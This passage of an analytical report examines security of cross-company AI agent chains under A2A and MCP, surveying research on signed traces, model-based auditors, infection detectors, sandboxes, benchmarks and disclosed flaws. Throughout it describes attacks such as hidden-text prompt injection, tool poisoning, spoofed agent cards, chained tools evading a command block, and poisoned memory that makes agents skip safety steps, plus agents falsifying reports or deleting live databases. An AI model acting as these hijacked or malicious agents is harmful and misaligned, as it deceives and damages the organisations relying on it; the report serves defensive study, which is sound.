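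Privacy is a more serious problem. Because each agent forwards the whole trace, the records agent would read the manufacturer's original request, although it needs only the supplier's registration number. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which each organisation keeps its own signed log, which stores hashes of a request's contents instead of the text. A company could later show the text to an auditor, who would check it against the hash. But the purchasing agent could no longer see from the hashes alone that the report contradicts the register search. A plain hash also gives little protection to a short value such as a registration number, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The log would have to add random data to each value before hashing it.

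### Why a broken link implicates two agents

Suppose the purchasing agent rejects step 4 because its signature is invalid. The vetting agent may have sent a bad signature, or the purchasing agent may have corrupted a good one to frame the vetting agent. No third party watched the exchange, so the auditor blames the link between the two agents and names both.

The auditor handles missed deadlines in a similar way. It asks every agent for the longest trace it has seen, then blames both the last recorded sender and the agent that should have received its message. If the trace stops at step 2, either the vetting agent never sent the request or the records agent never acted on it.

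Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of the two agents is malicious, but the proof assumes that every message between honest agents arrives unaltered and on time. Servers can fail, and an outage at the records company would put two honest companies under suspicion. A business should therefore treat the result as a reason to investigate.

They suggest that reputation can separate the two over time, because a malicious agent will keep turning up in broken links while its honest partners have clean records elsewhere. This works when agents often change partners. If the vetting company always hires the same records company, and the manufacturer sees neither of them working with anyone else, the manufacturer can't tell which one is at fault any better after ten broken links than after one.

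### Testing the 98% figure

Signatures can't expose an agent that follows the protocol but gives false information. To catch these agents, the auditor has gpt-6.1-sol read the trace of what each agent received, did and passed on, and identify the malicious one. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the auditor's recall is 98%, which is how often the agents it blamed included the culprit. Its precision is 83%, where blaming only the culprit scores 100% and blaming the culprit and one other agent scores 50%.

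Four attacks account for most of the gap. The signature checks caught them during the run, and each implicated two agents. On the other nine attacks, the model named the right agent 97% of the time. It was least accurate on false intermediate results, at 83%, and this weakness matters because a dishonest records agent would probably use that attack.

The researchers' prompt says that exactly one agent is an adversary and that the model must name one even if none is obviously malicious. (The paper's main text describes the assumption as "at most one", but the prompts in its appendix do not allow for zero.) Guessing among four agents would be right about a quarter of the time, so the auditor is clearly good at picking the culprit from a group of suspects. But a model that followed these instructions on a run with no adversary would accuse an innocent agent every time, and Laws and colleagues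 report no audits of such runs, so the rate of false accusations is unknown.

They argue that a user would call the auditor only after something had gone wrong. But things also go wrong without an attack. If 20 out of 100 reports involve a hostile agent and 80 involve honest mistakes, an auditor that always names someone will find about 20 culprits and label about 80 innocent agents malicious. The share of its accusations that are correct can't exceed the share of attacks among the cases it reviews. The manufacturer should let the auditor answer "none" and test it on clean runs and honest mistakes before acting on its verdicts.

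Finding which component caused an honest failure is harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the responsible component and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. With full records, the best method that only read the traces found the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Rerunning parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Without the agents' inputs, accuracy fell to 56% for the component and 19% for the step. Under opaque execution, a client of a remote agent would also lack those inputs. The models tested were older than gpt-6.1-sol, so current ones may do better.

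The experts did not always agree at first either, since blame depends partly on who was supposed to catch the mistake. In this benchmark, if one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to verify it fails to catch the error, the later agent is responsible. By that rule, if the records agent misread the register but the vetting company had promised to check its subcontractors' findings, the vetting agent would be to blame.

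Several differences could explain why Laws and colleagues got much better results. Their clean runs averaged only about three hops, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that longer records can bury the first error under irrelevant detail. An agent that demands another's memories is also easier to spot than one that misreads a document. The wording of the prompt made a large difference too. On seven of the attacks, accuracy in identifying the culprit was 64% with a prompt from an earlier benchmark, which asked who had made the mistake behind the wrong answer, and 96% with the new prompt, which lists an attacker's possible goals. Accuracy with the old prompt was lowest on stolen memories, at 14%, probably because the final answer was often correct, so there was no mistake to find.

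Even a correct verdict doesn't establish intent. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for auditing agents while they run, calls any agent that spreads corrupted information "malicious", including one that hallucinated or read a doctored website. If the supplier's white text fooled the vetting agent, a good auditor would name the vetting agent, even though the supplier was the attacker.

### Making logs hard to rewrite

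Without a common trace, investigators have to rely on each company's own logs. Hash links make changes visible, since altering an old entry breaks every link after it. But a company that holds its own signing key can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To avoid suspicion of this, it can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as a partner or a public register. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this with a blockchain. For two companies with a contract, e-mailing each other the latest hash every hour would probably be enough.

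Two other designs protect the log from the agent itself. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the system's kernel holds the signing key, so an attacker who hijacks the model can't forge entries from before the break-in. The system in *Bounded Agents* writes each entry before it lets the action run, so every action that goes through it has a record. Both designs protect an honest company from its own compromised agent, but a dishonest company could choose not to install them.

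Investigators also need a way to read the records. Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, built a program that first verifies a signed bundle of A2A records and then applies six fixed rules. The rules look for:

- a copycat agent card
- a skill that the card does not list
- a delegation loop that makes no progress
- a flood of paused tasks
- a request to a forbidden address
- active content, such as a script, that software displayed without cleaning it first.

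The program flagged all 120 runs that broke a rule and none of the 120 matched clean runs. Including clean runs made the test fairer, but it was still easy. The researchers built the bad runs to trigger these rules, and the small model always chose the same action within each group of 20, so the test amounts to about six cases repeated 20 times.

The program can also return "inconclusive" when evidence is missing, which Laws and colleagues' auditor cannot do. Alshammari and colleagues point out that a valid receipt ties a trusted key to a set of records, but does not prove who was responsible, why they acted, whether the records are complete, or whether the records were true when captured.

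The best protection against false entries is to compare them with a record that the suspect doesn't control. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tests this idea on agents that skip a safety step because a false entry in their memory marks it as done. Checking the entry against a ledger of real events never blocked an agent that had done the step. A filter that judged the entry by its wording blocked 33% of legitimate cases, because real and forged entries can use the same words. In the supplier check, the debt register's own access log could serve as the ledger. If the records agent claims that it searched the register on 3 May but the log has no such request, investigators can reject the claim even though the agent signed it.

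### Stopping the spread between agents

An audit comes too late for agents that have already passed on a false belief or a hidden instruction. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, describe this spread with an equation like those used for epidemics. If p is the share of infected agents, a is the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy partner and b is the chance that an infected agent recovers, then after one round of conversations in random pairs

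p′ = p + ½ap(1 − p) − bp.

While few agents are infected, the infected share grows by a factor of about 1 + a/2 − b per round, so the infection spreads if a is more than twice b. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the infected share grows by 10% per round and doubles in about seven rounds. A real outbreak would differ because companies don't delegate to random partners. A vetting agent with hundreds of clients could spread a false memory much faster than an agent with two.

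The experiment used 128 agents that exchange images. An attacker plants a doctored image that agents keep picking and passing on, and without a defence it reached every agent. To detect the infection, each agent rehearses conversations with itself in several roles. A healthy agent picks different images for different roles, while an infected one keeps picking the same image and giving similar answers. An agent that detects an infection searches its album for the doctored image and deletes it. With this defence, the infection never reached more than 7 of the 128 agents. In a separate test, the method wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of healthy agents.

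*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from "infected" agents, which are honest agents that an attacker has misled, because infected agents keep spreading the falsehood after the attacker is gone. Its detector reads all the messages between agents and uses the map of who talks to whom, on the principle that an infected agent must have a neighbour that is infected or an attacker. The system then replaces attackers and rewrites the replies of infected agents. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of agents that behaved maliciously after three rounds fell from 67.5% to 2.1% in attacks through tools, and from 38.3% to 6.1% in attacks on memory. The defence was less effective against misleading prompts, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3% on one set of questions.

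*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead monitors a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, and raises an alarm when they differ too much from those in normal runs. The method scored an average F1 of 0.94 when agents took turns in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they worked independently. G-Safeguard, a detector that relies on the communication map, averaged 0.71 and 0.43 in the same tests. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 rather than 0.43, which doesn't match its detailed results.) When the new method detects an attack, it pushes the activations back towards normal and has the agent answer again, so the agent can stay in the team. The paper does not test the method against an attacker who shifts the activations gradually to avoid detection.

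Its false-positive rate of 4% to 7%, though low for an experiment, is high for daily use. If one agent in 100 is compromised, a detector that catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones will raise about five false alarms for every genuine one.

All of these detectors need access that clients of remote agents rarely have.

| Method | What it needs | Who has this in the supplier check |
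|---|---|---|
| Signed trace and auditor | Readable messages from every hop | The manufacturer, if every company adopts the protocol |
| INFA-Guard | All messages between the agents, and the power to replace agents | Each company for its own agents; nobody for the whole chain |
| Activation-based detection | The model's internal values | An operator that runs an open-weight model itself |
| Rehearsed conversations | The agent's chat history and stored images | Each operator for its own agent |

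The vetting company can therefore check its own agent for an infection, and the manufacturer should ask whether it does. This helps when someone has hijacked an honest company's agent, but a hostile company can switch the detector off or lie about the result. Attested hardware could show that the detector was running, although the vetting company would have to accept a restriction that mainly benefits its clients. A platform that hosts all three agents could run INFA-Guard over the whole chain, but it would read everyone's messages, and all three companies would have to trust it.

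### Limits to set before anything goes wrong

The manufacturer can limit the harm from a bad chain by capping the number of hops, which requires no access to anyone's model. Clean runs in the experiments took about three hops and the worst attacks about 36, so a limit of ten would have stopped those attacks early and left room for ordinary detours. The steps in the signed trace are already numbered, and the buyer could add a maximum to the first message. Alshammari and colleagues treat a loop as an attack only if the task is also making no progress, because two honest agents may exchange several messages about one supplier.

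A hop limit wouldn't stop padding, because padding raised the number of hops by only 40% in the most expensive attack. To stop padding, the manufacturer needs a maximum message length and a budget for the whole task, with one party keeping the running total.

A2A sets no time limit on paused tasks, so every request should include a deadline, and each agent should leave enough time for the next one to reply. A remote agent can also limit how many paused tasks each client may have. Alshammari and colleagues raise an alarm only if the number of paused tasks passes a threshold while the service is slowing down, which avoids accusing a busy but honest client.

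None of these limits stops a false answer that arrives on time and within budget, so the manufacturer also needs good logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorization token, the time and the outcome of every A2A interaction, with an identifier that links each task to the one that caused it. Recording the token's permissions and hash is safer than recording the token itself, because someone who stole the log could use the token.

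The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the Act does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. The contract with the vetting company should therefore specify what the company and its subcontractors record, how long they keep the records, and how soon they must hand them over.

### After a bad purchase

When the manufacturer learns that the supplier is bankrupt, it should first prevent further losses. It stops sending tasks to the vetting agent, holds any orders that are based on that agent's reports, and revokes the credentials it issued. It also closes live-update connections, which A2A can leave open after revocation, and asks for running tasks to be canceled. It should not yet wipe the purchasing agent's memory, which may be evidence.

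Next, the manufacturer saves the agent cards, messages, reports and signed traces, and asks the other companies for theirs before they delete them. It also needs the public keys that were valid at the time and dated lists of revoked keys. Without these, nobody can tell whether a signature came from the vetting company or from someone who stole an old key. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) says that evidence of a delegation should identify who received the authority and what it covered, so the manufacturer should save the permissions along with the messages.

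The investigation can then start from the debt register. If the debts were added after the search, the report was correct when the vetting agent wrote it, and nobody in the chain lied. If they were already there and the records agent's signed reply lists them, the vetting agent left them out of the report. If the reply doesn't list them, the register's access log may show whether the records agent searched at all.

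The manufacturer should also recheck the vetting agent's other reports, starting with those for the largest orders, because a poisoned memory could have affected any of them. The vetting company should warn its other clients for the same reason.

If the contract makes the vetting company liable for its subcontractors, the manufacturer can claim its money back without proving which agent failed. It still needs to find out which one failed before it uses either agent again. If a model identifies one agent as the cause, a person should check that finding against the signed messages, because the finding alone is too weak to justify dropping a service provider. If the cause was a hijacked agent, the vetting company has to replace the agent's keys, clean its memory and close the route the attacker used. The manufacturer should then test the agent again from the beginning, because the earlier clean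 trials did not reveal this weakness.

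## How the research compares with work on tool servers

Many of the protections described so far are recent prototypes, so a buyer needs to know how mature the research behind them is. Research on tool servers is a fair comparison because MCP came out only five months before A2A.

Seven kinds of evidence help in judging how mature the research is: systematic analysis of the specification, measurements of deployed systems, shared benchmarks, disclosed vulnerabilities, defences that still work when attackers adapt to them, standards, and records of real-world incidents.

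### Large measurements of tool servers

The largest study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), covers 177,436 tools that developers published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. It measures what the tools can do and doesn't assess their security. Software sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein estimated usage from the downloads of 3,854 servers, though a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. By this estimate, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage, so a hijacked agent can now do more damage than it could two years ago.

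Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for flaws in the source code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, which they collected between April and July 2025. Their program, SCAN-MCP, works in three stages:

1. It finds each tool in the source code and extracts the code that the tool runs.
2. A language model identifies where untrusted data can enter each tool, which dangerous operations the data can reach, and whether one tool's output could feed another. Fixed rules then discard implausible chains of tools.
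3. The model drafts an attack for each remaining suspicion and predicts its visible effect, such as a new file.

The second stage can catch tools that are dangerous only in combination. In one example, a server has a tool that writes files and a tool that runs commands but blocks the command for deleting files. An attacker uses the first tool to write a script containing the blocked command, then has the second tool run the script. The block fails because the second tool checks only the command it is given, not the contents of the script.

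SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 suspected flaws, 31% of which are chains involving more than one tool. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of the flaws, from a sample of 100 servers, on an isolated machine. They confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains. When they ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, none of the 19 attacks worked, which is good evidence that combining the tools caused the harm.

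If the same share of the other reports is correct, about 22,000 are real. The number of distinct flaws is probably lower, because several reports can describe one defect. But a version of SCAN-MCP with fewer filters confirmed 44 more flaws on the same 100 servers, so the standard version missed at least a quarter of the flaws there.

Source code doesn't show how owners configure their servers, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted servers over the internet for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidates from search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one an MCP greeting, and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records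 from a company that had meant to keep the server internal.

They then tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common flaws, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved the feature that lets new clients register automatically. The share of flawed servers is probably lower among OAuth servers in general, because the tests required automatic registration and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which are likely to be safer.

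*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 live servers in July 2026 and listed 380 of them (92%) under "authentication deficiencies". That category appears to be broader than a missing login, and the study found its servers in a different way from Zhou and colleagues, so comparing the two doesn't show that logins became rarer. Repeated scans that use one definition would be needed to tell whether tool servers are getting safer.

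### Benchmarks and sandboxes

*MCPTox* (2025) tests tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent reads the description while choosing a tool, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real servers, and that attacks on OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded 72.8% of the time. That model is long out of date, so the test cases are now more useful than the score.

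*MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 types of attack. It includes malicious servers, attacks on unencrypted connections, and a client with a known flaw that lets a hostile server run commands on the user's computer. It also tests defences on tool servers, including the firewalls that Abdelnabi and colleagues designed for agents representing different parties.

Acharya and Gupta compared these two benchmarks and a third, MCP-SafetyBench, with their own list of 23 types of attack. None of the three fully covers more than about a quarter of the list, and none covers confusion between MCP and A2A when one agent uses both. They also rated 12 published defences and found that none covers more than 34% of the threats, while they give their own design a "theoretical coverage" of 91%. However, these percentages are shares of a list that they wrote themselves, and they don't reflect how common each attack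 is. A defence that stops the two most common attacks could therefore protect a company better than one that stops ten rare ones.

Sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach, is one of the more practical defences. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool server a list of permissions, much like those of a phone app. A server might be allowed to read one folder and contact one web address, and the sandbox blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't need to change. In tests on two kinds of computer, the sandbox added less than a millisecond per operation on average and a fraction of a second when the server started.

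A language model wrote the permission lists for 296 popular servers. The researchers sent 96 of these lists to the servers' developers, but most never answered. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them positive. A comparison with manually written lists for 48 servers is more convincing. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 permissions.

The sandbox stopped a malicious maps server from sending data to an unapproved address. It didn't stop a clock tool whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment tool used access it legitimately had. Bühler and colleagues tested fixed collections of malicious servers, so their results don't show how well the sandbox would resist an attacker who studied its permissions first.

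### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026, the security company OX Security challenged a basic part of MCP, the way an agent can start a tool server on its own computer. The agent passes a command to Anthropic's MCP software, which runs the command even if no tool server starts. If an application lets outsiders change that command, they can run anything they like on the application's machine.

OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, a program whose users can add their own tool servers, and traced it to Anthropic's code. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic called this expected behaviour. It told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later advised caution with this way of starting servers and left developers responsible for securing it.

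Anthropic is right that the function exists to start programs, and an application that passes a stranger's text to any such function is unsafe. But the argument about approval doesn't fit every case. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists applications that accepted commands from users who had not logged in. It also describes an attack on Windsurf, a programming tool, that needed no action from the user. OX proposed that Anthropic's software accept only approved commands, which would protect many applications at once. This would create extra work for developers who start unusual servers, but that work seems modest compared with fixing each application separately.

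OX Security estimates that the flaw affects up to 200,000 servers and software with more than 150 million downloads. These figures are weak evidence of danger, because downloading an application doesn't mean it accepts commands from outsiders, and OX sells a product that detects the problem. Its practical tests are stronger evidence. OX ran commands on six live services and got a harmless test entry into nine of 11 MCP catalogues. It also lists ten vulnerable products under nine CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Three of the ten products had a fix when OX published the list.

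The A2A specification leaves a similar question, about client identity and ownership of contexts, to implementers. In both cases, a change to the shared software or specification would reach developers who never read the security advice.

### Tests of remote agents

Research on remote agents started later than research on tool servers but has moved quickly. In July 2025, *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) reported that there were no quantitative security benchmarks for systems of agents, and only proposed how to build one. That November, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) reported tests in which looser configurations of the ACP protocol allowed data tampering and leaks.

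Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) then built *A2ASecBench*, which they describe as the first security benchmark specifically for A2A. They adapted the A2A project's official demonstration software to travel, healthcare and finance, with one coordinating agent and three remote agents, and tried six attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | Success with a commercial-grade filter |
|---|---|---|---|
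| Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of an honest agent's card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Hides functions that the card does not mention | 100% | Not tested |
| Task flooding | Opens many tasks and leaves them paused | 100% | 85–91% |
| Endless cycle | Makes agents pass work around in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
| Request forgery | Makes an agent fetch an internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
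| Script injection | Puts active code in a result | 100% | 91–94% |

The filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, probably did best against request forgery because an internal web address is easy to recognise in a message, whereas a single message in a flood of paused tasks can look harmless.

The definitions of success make some of these results look worse than they are. Script injection counts as successful when the client receives a result that contains the test code, even if no browser runs it. In the spoofing test, the client has to pick the one honest card from eleven similar ones. Choosing at random would fail 91% of the time, so the models' failure rate of 82% is slightly better than chance. Checking signatures against a known key would avoid this problem.

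The attacks also worked outside A2A. All six succeeded at least 98% of the time on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), another protocol for connecting agents, and the three that applied to the agent framework LangGraph always succeeded. This suggests that the cause goes beyond a few badly worded rules in A2A. But Li and colleagues attacked demonstration systems, which companies may secure much better before customers use them.

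Defences have received less attention than attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of systems with several agents, found 44 whose main contribution is a security evaluation. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 also test a defence.

### Four protocols compared

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) directly compares MCP and A2A, along with ANP and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate how to communicate. It rates the likelihood and impact of twelve risks in setting up, running and updating a system, such as weak identity checks, excessive permissions and unsigned updates.

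MCP and Agora were rated high risk while systems are running, and A2A was rated moderate. ANP had the strongest identity checks, but its layers can spread the damage once an attack succeeds. No protocol was low risk throughout.

These ratings are informed opinions, and they probably overstate the gap between MCP and A2A. Anbiaee and colleagues credit A2A with OAuth logins, but A2A lets each operator choose the login method, and MCP has its own OAuth rules. They also describe agent cards as unsigned, although version 1.0 of A2A supports optional signatures.

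Their experiment covers only MCP. The researchers connected a client to two servers, one run by an approved payment provider and the other by an attacker, and both servers offered a payment tool with the same name. The researchers then counted how often a request meant for the approved provider went to the attacker.

| How the client chooses | Situation | Wrong provider, out of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
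| Takes the first match | Approved provider listed first | 0 |
| Takes the first match | Attacker listed first | 100 |
| Takes the best description | Approved provider's looks more trustworthy | 0 |
| Takes the best description | Attacker's looks more trustworthy | 100 |
| Takes the best description and breaks ties at random | Both descriptions are identical | 52 |

The experiment confirms that MCP doesn't require a client to tie a tool's name to its provider, but the numbers add little to that finding. Under the first four conditions, the client follows a fixed rule, so all 100 trials give the same result. In the last condition, the client in effect chooses between two providers at random, and 52 is close to the expected 50. The researchers also wrote the client's selection rules, so the results don't show how often real products choose the wrong provider. A developer can prevent the mistake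 by storing the approved server's identity with the tool's name and refusing any other match.

Anbiaee and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't apply directly to A2A, because A2A connects agents to other agents and a test would need a new definition of success. The closest counterpart is the spoofing test in *A2ASecBench*. In both, a client chooses between an honest provider and its imitators based on text that the imitators can copy. But a wrong choice can do more harm with A2A, because a false vetting agent receives the whole task and can ask for more information, while a payment tool receives a few fixed fields.

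### The seven criteria

| Criterion | Tool servers | Remote agents |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the specification | Acharya and Gupta, April 2026: a formal model of MCP and 23 types of attack | Lotfi and colleagues, September 2026: eleven weaknesses in A2A |
| Measurement of deployed systems | Zha and colleagues, November 2026: code of 10,121 servers. Zhou and colleagues, May 2026: logins on 7,973 live servers | Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, November 2026: text of 310 public agent cards |
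| Shared benchmarks | *MCPTox*, August 2025: 45 real servers. *MCPSecBench*, August 2025: 17 types of attack | Li and colleagues, 2026: six attacks on official demonstrations |
| Disclosed vulnerabilities | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026: nine CVE numbers. OX Security, April 2026: nine more | Varonis, July 2026: takeover of agents in Google's Dialogflow CX. *aip bench*, 2026: 14 flaws in payment software for agents |
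| Defences against adaptive attackers | Bühler and colleagues, July 2026: fixed attacks only | Wang and colleagues, 2026: a voting rule that withstood attacks designed against it |
| Standards | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026: MCP login rules, revised three times by November 2025 | *Beyond Proof of Possession*, 2026: two September drafts on delegation chains |
| Incidents in use | Stein, March 2026: agents with tools deleted live databases and sent cryptocurrency to criminals | Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, November 2026: one public card that tries to steer other agents' recommendations |

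Research on remote agents is furthest behind in measurement, partly because so few agents publish a card. The study of those cards also didn't send the agents any tasks, so it doesn't show how many of them accept work from anyone, which is one of the first things researchers established about tool servers.

Work on agents is arguably ahead of work on tool servers in analysing the specification. Lotfi and colleagues traced each weakness to the text of the A2A specification and used software to check three of their fixes. Acharya and Gupta built a formal model of MCP, but their coverage figures come from matching defences to a list of threats.

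Neither field has handled adaptive attackers well. The voting rule from Wang and colleagues is a promising but limited exception. A checker for agent cards has not yet been tested against attackers who change their cards over time, a test that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave to future work.

MCP has had more time than A2A to settle its login rules. Its first version had no login requirement for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 introduced OAuth 2.1 for web connections, and one in June required servers to check that a token was meant for them. The November revision changed the preferred way for clients to register. Zha and colleagues note that authorization under MCP is still optional. A2A can reuse much of this work for a single hop. Its harder problem is carrying a principal's identity and limits through several companies, and the standards for doing that are still drafts.

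A standard way of testing agents may also emerge. The July internet draft *Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (Han, 2026) proposes tests for indirect prompt injection, confused deputies, chains of tool calls and the ability to trace an output back to its input. Buyers could use these tests to compare vendors, but the benchmark is only a proposal.

The incidents in the table are hard to compare. Stein doesn't attribute the deleted databases or the stolen cryptocurrency to MCP, and those cases involved agents as well as tools. The public card contains an attempt to manipulate other agents, but the scan didn't test whether it had succeeded. These cases are too few to show that remote agents are safer than tool servers.

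### Findings that transfer to remote agents

Much of the research on tool servers also applies to remote agents, especially the work on text, which makes the gap in research less serious. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues say that eight of their ten attacks on agent cards work directly on MCP descriptions, while the other two, which involve web addresses and missing fields, need some adaptation. The same attacks work because, in both cases, a model reads a stranger's description while deciding what to use. Defenders can therefore use the same methods to check both kinds of text, although they have to test the methods again on cards.

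Lessons about logins also apply, because both protocols can use OAuth. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 log in to another service on the user's behalf. Such a server is much like a vetting agent that forwards a request to a records agent. In both cases, the receiving service needs to identify which user and which program the request comes from.

Checks on web addresses stopped the request forgery disclosed in several organisations' MCP servers in October 2026, and they would work equally well in a remote agent. The vetting company and the manufacturer can each run their own tool servers in a sandbox, which would limit the damage if a server were malicious, but the manufacturer can't sandbox the vetting company's agent.

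The finding that harmless tools can be dangerous together also applies to agents, but the method behind it mostly does not. SCAN-MCP needs the source code of every tool on a server, and the researchers confirmed attacks by resetting the server to a clean state and rerunning the attacks. The manufacturer doesn't have the vetting agent's code and can't reset its memory. Under opaque execution, only the operator could run such a scan, and it would have to include the language model's choices, which are not in the code.

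The success rates don't transfer either. An attack that fools an agent 73% of the time through a tool's description could work more or less often through a conversation, where the attacker can read each reply and try again. The coin-toss result from the payment experiment doesn't show how a purchasing agent would choose between two vetting companies.

Some problems barely arise with a simple tool server. When the manufacturer calls a company register directly, it doesn't have to worry that the register passed its bids to a subcontractor, or work out which of three companies left a debt out of the answer. The signed records that Laws and colleagues tested deal with the second problem, and better sandboxes or login pages would not replace them.

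### Why tool servers are still insecure

The larger literature on tool servers has not made them secure. Two in five of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no login, and many of the products on OX's list had no fix when OX published it. More papers about remote agents may therefore not help the manufacturer much by themselves.

Many flaws in tool servers persist even though developers know how to prevent them. An owner can require a login, restrict which addresses a server may contact and stop strangers from supplying commands. Researchers have identified these fixes, so the remaining work is to get owners to adopt them through safer default settings, contracts or product rules. The main exception is prompt injection, which has no complete fix for tools or agents.

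For remote agents, the necessary security methods often don't exist. The manufacturer can insist that the vetting company require logins and run its tools in sandboxes, but there is no established test for whether a report is invented or whether two agents in the chain are colluding. Requiring every company to adopt the best current practice would therefore improve security much more for tool servers than for delegation.

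Measurements help even when they don't lead to quick repairs. A buyer who knows how many tool servers have no login will check for one before connecting. A comparable study of remote agents would send harmless tasks to public ones and record which require a login, pass work to subcontractors or return invented results. The operators would have to consent, because the tasks cost them money. The study could start with the public cards that researchers have already found.
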